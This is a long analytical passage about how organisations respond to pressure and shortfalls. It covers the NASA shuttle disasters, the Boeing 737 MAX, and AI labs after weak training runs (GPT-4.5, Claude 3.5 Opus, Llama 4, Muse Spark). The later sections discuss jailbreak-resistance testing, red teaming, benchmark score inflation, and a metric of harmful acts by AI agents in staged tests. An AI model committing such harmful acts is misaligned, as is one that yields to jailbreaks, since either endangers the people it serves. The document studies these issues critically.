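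In Vaughan's account, schedules and budgets influenced what everyone at NASA considered normal, but managers didn't consciously trade safety for an earlier launch. Some testimony supports her. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying as long as conditions stayed within past experience. Seven weeks before the accident, Thiokol asked NASA to close its file on the O-ring problem, although engineers were still looking for a solution.

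Other evidence fits Vaughan's theory less well. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but it hadn't. In July 1985, Boisjoly had warned Thiokol in writing that a failed joint could kill a crew. The theory explains how most people came to accept the damage better than it explains why the people who objected had so little influence.

If she is right, a lab's standards could fall a long way without anyone deciding to cut safety, as in Rasmussen's model.

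### Columbia: a fixed date and a familiar fault

Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. NASA's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) lists photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. As shuttles kept landing safely, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem.

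In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit part of a booster on another shuttle, Atlantis. NASA's photographic analysts recommended classifying this as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have obliged NASA to solve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers had used that classification every previous time they noticed foam missing from the same part of the tank. This time they refused, and asked for a report by 5 December, after the next launch, which was due on 10 November. They later postponed the report until after Columbia's flight.

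At the time, NASA was trying to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on schedule. According to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*, Node 2's launch was planned for 19 February 2004, a date NASA had agreed with Congress in 2001, when the station was late and over budget. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the deadline "artificial" and described the pressure it caused as intense. The Board concluded that the deadline had encouraged managers to keep flying after the foam strike on Atlantis.

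NASA had already closed a foam investigation in 1992 by declaring that the loss was not a safety issue, so the deadline can't explain how foam loss became acceptable. The deadline better explains the unusual decision in 2002 not to classify foam loss as an anomaly, since that classification would have threatened the schedule. But managers who had watched foam fall off for twenty years might have made the same decision without a deadline.

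During Columbia's flight, engineers requested images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The board saw this as a repeat of Challenger, because engineers again had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, which they couldn't do without the images.

The board also nearly blamed NASA for missing a pattern that probably wasn't there. Five of the seven known losses of foam from this part of the tank had happened on Columbia's flights, which looked like a warning. The board then realised that Columbia had more often carried a camera that could photograph the tank, so its foam losses were more likely to be recorded.

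### Boeing: a rival's aircraft and a promise about training

Boeing's position was closer to that of a lab whose model has fallen behind. Its rival Airbus had announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling airliner. Boeing responded in 2011 by putting new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Two of the resulting 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

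Democratic congressional staff collected about 600,000 pages of records before writing the US House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness at Boeing and poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to ASIS International, it also found several cases in which Boeing's efforts to compete with the Airbus A320neo had endangered passengers.

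Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. Skipping that training would save airlines money, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In 2013, Boeing employees discussed the risk that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and training.

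Boeing originally designed the MCAS software for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. The company later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail further, while relying on a single sensor to measure the angle of the wings to the air. In 2016, during this change, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In both crashes, MCAS reacted to a false sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

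In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in MCAS and called the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing's own employees. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the FAA also sometimes overruled its own experts. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did this certification work said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

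The contract and the meeting notes are good evidence that the training goal influenced how Boeing described MCAS, but they don't show that anyone knowingly accepted a high risk of a crash. The chief engineer of the MAX told the committee that he had approved the changes to MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, but the settlement stated that senior managers had not facilitated this. A jury acquitted one of those pilots in 2022.

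Boeing and the FAA said the certification had followed the rules. The committee's staff replied that, if so, the rules were inadequate.

### The projects that nobody investigated

Investigators start from an accident and look backwards, so they rarely study organisations that faced the same pressure and had no accident. Suppose 900 of 1,000 large engineering projects are under heavy schedule pressure, and 1% of projects have a serious accident whether or not they are under pressure. Investigators would find heavy pressure in nine of the ten accidents, even though it caused none of them.

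NASA did sometimes cancel or change its plans under the same schedule pressure. The day before Challenger's last launch, managers called off an attempt because of strong winds. In 1985, they cancelled another mission days before launch because of a faulty satellite, and later that year they suspended landings in Florida after a shuttle blew a tire. The wind and the satellite were obvious problems, whereas the evidence about the O-rings was ambiguous and NASA had no launch rule for the temperature of the joints. Schedule pressure may matter most when a danger is uncertain, but a few examples from one agency aren't enough to establish that.

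The commission also found one risk that hadn't yet led to an accident. Two shuttles were due to carry Centaur, a rocket stage with highly volatile fuel, in May 1986. A missed launch would have meant waiting a year for the planets to line up again, and NASA had left out safety improvements to save time. After Challenger, NASA set aside more than $75 million for those improvements. Without the accident, the flights might have gone well and the public might never have learned of the omissions.

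### Giving safety staff their own money and authority

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office independent of NASA's programmes, whose head would report directly to the agency's Administrator. NASA created the office and hired its head from an aerospace company. It also set up a shuttle safety panel. The commission had wanted the panel to report to the shuttle's manager, but NASA made it report to the new head of safety. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, NASA officials thought this would make the panel more independent. NASA also reduced its planned maximum from 24 flights a year to 16.

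These changes did not last well enough to prevent the Columbia accident. The board found in 2003 that the safety organisation still lacked resources independent of the shuttle programme and had not spoken up effectively during the flight. An AI safety team could have a similar weakness if it reported to the chief executive but depended on product managers for its budget.

The board therefore proposed an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would set technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. Headquarters would fund the group directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA also created a separate engineering and safety centre, which would draw on about 250 people across the agency, according to Universe Today's *NASA Creates an Independent Safety Centre*.

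NASA adopted a version of the technical authority, which was tested in June 2006. The agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off the tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery returned safely. Unlike in 1986, the objections had reached the person in charge. But the two officials had no veto despite their independence, and they chose not to appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

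The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another fatal accident, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would be about two-thirds. NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting shuttles in orbit, so any improvement can't be attributed to the new authority alone.

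After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who certify aircraft on its behalf, and Boeing changed who managed them. In 2024 an expert panel convened by the FAA found that the new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but that retaliation was still possible because Boeing could influence those employees' pay and their ranking for layoffs.

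## OpenAI and Anthropic after weak runs, 2024–2025

Outsiders know far less about any disappointing training run than investigators learned about the Challenger disaster. The evidence about Orion, which OpenAI eventually released as GPT-4.5, consists of anonymous employees' remarks to reporters, a system card, and a company video in which staff discuss the run. There is even less evidence about Claude 3.5 Opus, because Anthropic never released it.

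### What OpenAI planned

OpenAI began work on a successor to GPT-4 around the time of that model's release in March 2023. Its first setback came within months, when it scrapped Arrakis, a model meant to make ChatGPT cheaper to run. Fortune (2023) relayed a report that this disappointed some executives at Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer. Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI GPT-5 is costing $500 Million per training run and still failing* (2025), which reprints Wall Street Journal reporting, describes Arrakis as a sluggish test of a design for Orion. Microsoft expected Orion around mid-2024.

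Accounts of the target differ. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes on OpenAI's video, reports that staff had wanted a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. Nobody can measure that directly, but another remark from the video, quoted by the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood, helps to explain it. By convention, each whole GPT number stands for a hundredfold increase in scale. Two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one, so a tenfold increase goes halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which on this account is what OpenAI planned and built.

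In *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, however, Kahn (2025) reported that two former employees said OpenAI had meant Orion to be GPT-5 but never got a big enough improvement across the board. Epoch AI also thinks this is likely. Both accounts could be true if executives planned a tenfold run and hoped the result would be good enough to call GPT-5. According to Wall Street Journal extracts in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, executives decide whether a model is smart enough to be GPT-5 largely by gut feeling. OpenAI has published no target score, so outsiders can't work out how far Orion fell short.

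### What went wrong

OpenAI finished a first round of training its Orion model in September 2024. Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that Orion had not performed as well as the company wanted. It struggled with unfamiliar coding questions, partly because OpenAI had too little code to train it on. It also improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3.5. In December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had made at least two large runs, each costing about half a billion dollars in compute, and both had fallen short. Two months earlier, investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion, largely because its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that GPT-5 would be a significant leap.

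The staff in the video did not call the run a disappointment, and said people had liked the model much more than they expected. They were speaking for the company, so this is weak evidence against the press reports. But they did describe a hard run that took hundreds of people and "almost all of OpenAI's effort", as Deciphr AI quotes them, and began with known problems still unsolved. One fault in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, caused several problems that seemed unrelated until an engineer traced it. The team also found that the supply of some kinds of data had become a tighter limit than compute.

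A shortage of data makes a model more expensive to run. In the first section's example of a run with ten times Chinchilla's compute, the lab increased parameters and data equally, for a predicted loss of 1.921 and about three times Chinchilla's serving cost. If the lab has no more data, all the extra compute must go into parameters, which gives a slightly worse predicted loss of 1.929 and ten times Chinchilla's serving cost. GPT-4.5 was very expensive, which fits this pattern, but OpenAI has not published its size or how much data it used.

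GPT-4.5 had a good loss. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that, in the record OpenAI's Pachocki published in 2026, its loss is close to that of GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. So the run may have reached a good loss without producing the abilities OpenAI wanted. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* summarises a report that some changes to pretraining had worked on small models but not on large ones, which suggests that the run also missed OpenAI's forecast for its loss. A model can have a lower loss than all its predecessors and still improve less than its developer planned. OpenAI has not published its forecasts.

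### Release under a lesser name

OpenAI spent about five more months on Orion and released it on 27 February 2025 as GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) called it a "research preview" and said it was not a replacement for GPT-4o. The table gives some of the scores OpenAI published that day. The third model, o3-mini, is a reasoning model OpenAI released in January.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
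|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test here and answered far more factual questions correctly than o3-mini. But o3-mini was much better at mathematics and fixing software, and far cheaper. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million of output, which Kahn put at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Most subscribers had to wait at least a week for it because OpenAI was short of chips.

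OpenAI also warned at launch that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in its API, the service other companies use to build on its models. In April it announced it would withdraw the model from the API in July, less than five months after release.

The five months of extra work are evidence that OpenAI didn't rush out a weak model to recover its money. Competition may still have influenced the release date. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1 in January, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same week as GPT-4.5.

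### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI (2025) wrote in the original system card that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", although it was the company's largest language model. OpenAI deleted the line hours later, and Kahn could not establish why. In its launch post that day, OpenAI had described the model as "at the frontier" of unsupervised learning (pretraining).

The "frontier" label matters because AI companies have made safety promises about frontier models. In its safety framework of December 2023, OpenAI promised to test all its frontier models for catastrophic risks. In April 2025 it released another model, GPT-4.1, without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI did publish a system card for GPT-4.5 and ran the tests in its framework, so the label made no visible difference in that case.

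A disappointing run makes the word "frontier" ambiguous. GPT-4.5 was a frontier model by size or training compute, but not by capability, since it scored below o1 and o3-mini on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities. A lab that defines the word by capability can exempt a disappointing model from its rules for frontier models. That is defensible while the model is weaker, but the lab might later give the same pretrained model the reasoning training it lacked, and the result could be considerably more dangerous.

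### How OpenAI tested GPT-4.5

OpenAI ran automated tests for dangerous abilities on GPT-4.5 during training, on early post-trained versions and on the final model. Its safety advisory group rated the model a medium risk overall, with medium ratings for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and low ratings for hacking and acting autonomously. METR had seven days with an earlier version than the one customers received, and saw some of OpenAI's internal results. This difference between tested and released versions is a common problem when a lab keeps improving a model until shortly before release.

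OpenAI's red teaming of GPT-4.5 was lighter than it might have been. In human red teaming, people try to make a model misbehave and adapt their attacks to its answers. OpenAI instead relied mainly on two sets of attacks from earlier work on o3-mini and on deep research, its research agent, explaining that models still failed many of them. GPT-4.5 gave acceptable answers to 51% of the first set and 46% of the second. Those results are informative, but attacks written for other models may miss weaknesses specific to a new and much larger one.

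OpenAI's testing became lighter after the weak run, but no evidence links the two. The company's stated reason for the change had nothing to do with Orion's results or schedule, and no employee has publicly contradicted it. Orion's results also cannot explain OpenAI's best-known cut to safety work in 2024. The company broke up its superalignment team, to which it had pledged a fifth of its compute, in May, four months before those results.

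### Why OpenAI turned to post-training

The shortfall changed OpenAI's research. The Information reported that slower improvement had prompted the company to look for new techniques. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), OpenAI set up a "foundations team" to find ways of improving models as new training data ran short. This closely fits Cyert and March's account of problemistic search, since a problem prompted the search and it began close to the symptom.

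OpenAI, however, was working on reasoning models before Orion disappointed. The Decoder dates the company's breakthrough in reasoning to the end of 2023, and OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, the month Orion's first round of training ended. OpenAI probably responded to the weak run by putting more into a method it already had.

Post-training was working well. It alone took OpenAI from GPT-4o to o1, raising the score on Anthropic's internal capability index from 127 to 142.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

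Post-training was also cheaper to scale than pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that tripling the compute for post-training had become at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling post-training would cost an extra $4 million, while tripling pretraining would cost an extra $400 million. This advantage can't last long, because Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, the model's post-training would cost as much as its pretraining after eight months.

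OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 much more post-training, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long, given the pressure from rivals. Reinforcement learning is slower and more expensive with a larger model, and designing good tasks also takes time. So OpenAI instead gave a smaller model as much post-training as it could.

According to The Decoder, as late as June 2025 OpenAI didn't think any of the models it was developing were good enough to be called GPT-5. It released GPT-5 on 7 August. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench, about twice GPT-4.5's score, though the model trailed competitors on some tests of abstract reasoning.

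Epoch AI's argument about market pressure is plausible, but it is an outsider's inference. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheap to serve. Epoch AI gives this explanation less weight, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to train a smaller one.

When GPT-4.5 came out, Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) cited cost, a scarcity of good data and diminishing returns as reasons for the industry to look beyond ever larger pretraining runs. OpenAI returned to such runs in 2026 with GPT-5.5, which The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* describes as the first model since GPT-4.5 for which OpenAI fully redid pretraining.

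The move to reasoning may have made OpenAI's models safer in one respect. On StrongReject, which measures how well a model resists the most effective known tricks for getting forbidden answers, o1 scored 0.87 out of 1, GPT-4o 0.37 and GPT-4.5 0.34. But heavier use of reinforcement learning brings the alignment problems that Anthropic has warned about. OpenAI also changed GPT-5's training on risky requests to favor a helpful but safe answer over a flat refusal. None of these sources attributes that change to Orion.

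### Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic released three Claude 3 models in March 2024, the most powerful being Opus. It then updated the other two and announced on its website that 3.5 Opus would follow later that year. According to NDTV's copy of the Bloomberg report, Anthropic trained the model and found it better than the old Opus, but not by as much as it should have been, given its size and cost. Anthropic has published no figures, and the description of the results comes from one anonymous person.

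By October, Anthropic had removed the promise from its website. A spokesperson called this a marketing decision to list only models that were available and had benchmark results. On a podcast the next month, chief executive Dario Amodei said Anthropic still planned to release 3.5 Opus but would not commit to a date. The model never came out, and the next Opus was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

In December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported instead that 3.5 Opus had turned out well and that Anthropic was keeping it for internal use, where it produced training data and judged answers to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that was right, 3.5 Opus was too expensive to sell rather than too weak. Amodei wrote the following month that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released two versions of 3.5 Sonnet by then, and he did not specify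 whether he meant both.

None of these accounts mentions a change in Anthropic's safety staff, compute or testing, so they don't show that the shortfall affected its safety work. Anthropic held back a model it had publicly promised, so it didn't give in to any pressure to release it, but its reason seems to have been the model's cost rather than concern about safety.

### Using a large model to teach smaller ones

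Labs do use large models to teach small ones, whether or not Anthropic did so with 3.5 Opus. In distillation, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a large model gives to each possible next token. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only from the sentence "I really like chocolate" that the last word was "chocolate". A large model might give "chocolate" a probability of 50%, "music" 10% and "concrete" almost zero, so the small model learns much more from the same sentence. The large model can also write worked examples for the small one to imitate, or grade its attempts during reinforcement learning.

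Generating training data for other models is a good use for a model that is too expensive to sell. A lab has to run a commercial model for every customer request, but it can run a teacher model once and reuse its output. Even at GPT-4.5's API price, ten billion tokens of training examples would cost $1.5 million, and OpenAI would pay less. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI used GPT-4.5 this way, but it did train GPT-4.5 partly on data from smaller models.

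The main safety drawback is that outsiders learn little about the teacher. If OpenAI had kept GPT-4.5 for internal use, the public would probably never have seen its results on StrongReject. A small model can pick up a fault from its teacher, such as a habit of inventing facts, and its testers may find the fault without learning where it came from. The lab can still test the small model before customers get it, but staff may meanwhile be using the untested teacher on the company's own systems.

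Regulators could also underestimate the small model. Epoch AI asks whether its training compute should include the compute that went into the teacher. If a rule applies only above a training compute threshold and doesn't count the teacher's compute, it may not cover a small model that learned from a very large one.

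## Meta after Llama 4, Behemoth and Avocado

Meta had three disappointing models in a row between April 2025 and March 2026. It released Llama 4, apparently abandoned Behemoth and delayed Avocado. Journalists covered all three, and a departing senior scientist described some of what had happened, so Meta has the fullest public record of how one lab responds to repeated disappointments. However, Meta put new people in charge after Behemoth, so different managers made the later decisions.

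### Llama 4: a weak model and a flattering score

On 4 April 2025, The Information reported that Meta had repeatedly postponed Llama 4 because it performed worse than expected on technical benchmarks, and that Meta feared it would trail OpenAI's models in some respects. According to MT Newswires' summary of the report, *Meta Platforms Plans to Debut Llama 4 AI Model in April* (2025), Meta might delay the release again. Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April. Both were open-weight models, which outsiders could download and run on their own computers.

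*The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement, advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores, on a scale where a model with a 40-point lead over another wins about 56% of the time.

Meta got the 1417 score with what it called an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, not the version people could download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the leaderboard added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

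Within days, the leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters (statement reprinted in Willison, 2025). They also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and changed their rules.

### How testing many versions inflates a score

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 models on the main leaderboard just before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested the next most on the main leaderboard, with 10. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they never released.

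Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model whose true score is 1300, and each copy gets 300 votes against equally good opponents. Luck typically moves each score up or down by about 20 points. The highest of the 27 scores will average about 1340, so a developer that publishes only that one gains about 40 points without improving the model. With 3,000 votes per copy, luck typically moves each score by only about 6 points, and the highest will average about 1313.

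Arena replied that the effect was small, around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to what this kind of calculation gives. The gain also disappears as new visitors vote on the published version, because the developer can't choose among those votes. Arena objected that a simulation in the study, which showed much larger gains, used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions.

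Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them worked. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena answered that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference could be luck. That is true, but a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from that luck.

Versions of a model also differ in their true appeal to voters. If that appeal typically varies by 20 points, choosing the best of 27 versions adds almost 40 points to the score, and more votes will not remove that gain. Two different versions of another Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059. Arena regards this kind of gain as a real improvement and argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That defence is fair if the developer then releases the model it tested, but Meta did not release the experimental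 Maverick.

Cohere competes with Meta, and Arena was defending its own rules, so both sides had an interest in the dispute. Singh and colleagues didn't have the scores of Meta's private versions, so they couldn't measure how much Meta had gained. Other developers also tested privately, so the number of Meta's tests doesn't prove that it ran them because its model was weak. But Meta ran the most tests, and did so while it was reportedly delaying Llama 4 over poor results.

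### Meta's denial and LeCun's account

Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the benchmark questions. VentureBeat reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI group, called this "simply not true". He blamed the models' uneven quality on faults in how various services had set them up, and wrote that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready.

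Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave a different account to the Financial Times. Heikkilä's *Computer scientist Yann LeCun* quotes him admitting that the "results were fudged a little bit" and reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

Both men could be right. Suppose one version of a model scores 80 on mathematics and 60 on coding, and another scores 65 and 75. If the company publishes 80 and 75 as one model's scores, it is reporting a result that neither version achieved, even if neither was trained on the test questions.

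LeCun probably did not witness much of this directly. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first Llama. He also considers such models a dead end and was leaving to start a company based on another approach. But the leaderboard's statement confirms at least one case of what he described.

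He also told the Financial Times that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pressed the generative AI group to work faster, and that communication then broke down. The group passed over his researchers' new ideas for ones that were "essentially safe and proved". This resembles threat rigidity, but in LeCun's account it happened before Llama 4 failed. The pressure may therefore have helped cause the weak model, and any signs of haste at Meta in 2025 may not have been a response to the disappointing result.

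None of these accounts describes a cut in safety testing. Meta's model card for Scout and Maverick, which appears in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, lists tests for help with chemical and biological weapons, risks to children and cyberattacks. It gives no results, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the tests were. Any mistake would have been hard to correct, because Meta can't recall a model people have already downloaded.

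### Behemoth: the teacher that Meta didn't release

Meta had also planned a much larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters. Behemoth is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, so it uses only 288 billion parameters per token. When Meta released the two smaller models, it said Behemoth was still in training but already beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks.

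We can roughly estimate the size of the run from Meta's figures. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so 30 trillion tokens would need about 5 × 10^25 operations. Meta used 32,000 chips, each performing 390 trillion operations a second. At that rate, pretraining would take about 48 days and 37 million chip-hours, five times as many as Scout and Maverick took together. If a chip-hour costs $2, that is about $74 million, excluding experiments and post-training.

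Meta first planned to release Behemoth at its LlamaCon developer conference in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*. Meta then moved the release to June, and in May the Wall Street Journal reported a further delay to the autumn or later. Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, notes that Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

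The Journal's sources blamed the model's performance. Engineers were struggling to improve it, and staff questioned whether its small gains over earlier models justified a release, according to investingLive's *Meta delays rollout of flagship AI model amid internal performance concerns* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025) reports that Meta also worried Behemoth wouldn't live up to the company's earlier claims. Meta had praised the model in April, so a weak release would have been more embarrassing. That publicity seems to have made Meta more reluctant to release Behemoth, although publicity usually adds pressure to release.

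Meta seems never to have released Behemoth. In *Llama 4*, on his personal website, Lockwood writes that the company abandoned it because of poor performance. *Life After Llama*, an article on Meta's next model, supports this indirectly by describing that model, released in April 2026, as the company's first in a year.

The run was still useful to Meta, which had trained Maverick partly to match Behemoth's predictions. Many people could therefore download a model trained partly on Behemoth's predictions, but the Llama 4 model card has no safety results for Behemoth itself. Those results are missing because Meta used an unreleased model as a teacher, as it had planned from the start, and not because the run was disappointing.

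### A new lab and new leaders

When the Journal reported the Behemoth delay in May 2025, it also reported that executives were frustrated with the Llama 4 team and might restructure the group. In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and became LeCun's manager. Meta tried to recruit researchers from its rivals with offers of up to $100 million.

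Fortune and LeCun both link these changes to Llama 4. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg had shifted towards releasing language models and products quickly, particularly after Llama 4 fell short and lagged behind OpenAI and Google. LeCun said Zuckerberg had "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the generative AI group. He also said Zuckerberg was upset about how the team had presented the results, so embarrassment, as well as a weak model, may have prompted the reorganisation.

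Meta could afford a response that few labs could match. It planned $115 billion to $135 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Reuters. This fits Audia and Greve's argument that a firm with large resources sees a shortfall as a gap to close rather than a threat to its survival.

In October 2025 Meta also laid off about 600 people from the new division, mostly in its older research, product and infrastructure teams, but spared Wang's own group of frontier model builders. Some of those laid off had worked under the leaders Zuckerberg had lost confidence in. But after four months of expensive hiring, the company also had overlapping teams, which would be a reason for layoffs at almost any firm.

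The evidence that a disappointing model led to a reorganisation is therefore stronger for Meta than for any other lab discussed so far, but neither source mentions safety work. A rapid deployment strategy could leave testers with less time. This is a guess about Meta's later behaviour that can be checked against its next model.

### Avocado and the first Muse Spark

Wang's division spent nine months rebuilding Meta's training methods. Meta planned to release the division's next model, code-named Avocado, in mid-March 2026. On 12 March the New York Times reported that Meta had delayed it until at least May. In internal tests, Avocado trailed the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in reasoning, programming and writing, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*. It beat Meta's previous model and Google's Gemini 2.5, but not Gemini 3.0. A person familiar with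 the matter separately told Reuters much the same.

Meta delayed Avocado even though it improved on Meta's own past results, because it fell short of its rivals'. This suggests that Meta's aspiration level depended mainly on its rivals' performance.

Meta's leaders also discussed temporarily licensing Gemini from Google, but had not decided when the Times published its report. With a license, Meta could have used Gemini in its products instead of releasing a weak model, but only for as long as Google was willing to supply a competitor.

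On 8 April, less than four weeks after the Times report, Meta released a model called Muse Spark. *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins*, an article on the launch, identifies it as Avocado. If so, Meta released Avocado about three and a half weeks after the original date, well before May. Muse Spark may instead have been a smaller or earlier member of the same family, and not the model in the Times report. There is little public evidence to settle this.

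Meta described Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which the company has to show that its methods work on each generation before it trains a larger one. It also said its new methods could match Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute, according to Fortune (2026). Scaling in steps should make a disappointing run cheaper and easier to abandon, since the company finds problems before it has paid for the largest model.

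The new model led on some health and image benchmarks but trailed in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out long tasks with software tools. *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, from systems-analysis.ru, reports that the model's Contemplating mode, which runs several agents on a problem in parallel, scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects.

In July 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, designed partly to fix the weaknesses in coding and agentic work. Fortune (2026) reported that it still trailed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on one coding leaderboard. Zuckerberg emphasised Muse Spark's very low cost. By mid-2026 Meta had recovered enough to compete in several areas but hadn't caught up everywhere.

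Meta also stopped giving away the weights of its main model. Meta can monitor how a closed model is used, repair its safeguards and withdraw it. The motive may have been mostly commercial, since Outlook Business' *Meta Delays Avocado AI Model Launch to May* describes Wang as leading a shift towards proprietary, paid models.

### What Meta published about Muse Spark's safety

Unlike the Llama 4 model card, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives detailed results, some of them unflattering. The table shows a few of the scores as percentages, with a dash where Meta reported none.

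| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving practical problems in virology | 49.7 | 49.5 | – | 46.9 |
| Cyberattack skills (CyberGym) | 43.5 | – | 66.6 | – |
| Refusing dangerous biology requests | 98.0 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |
| Giving in to repeated attempts to get forbidden answers | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
| Harmful acts in staged tests of AI agents | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

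Muse Spark was worse than Claude Opus 4.6 at cyberattacks, as one might expect of a model that is weak at coding, but about as good as its rivals at virology. Meta concluded that, without safeguards, the model was "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons under its safety framework. It added safeguards, including refusals and monitoring, and judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower". So a model that disappoints its developer overall can still be dangerous in some areas, and a lab can't safely skip tests just because its model isn't the best.

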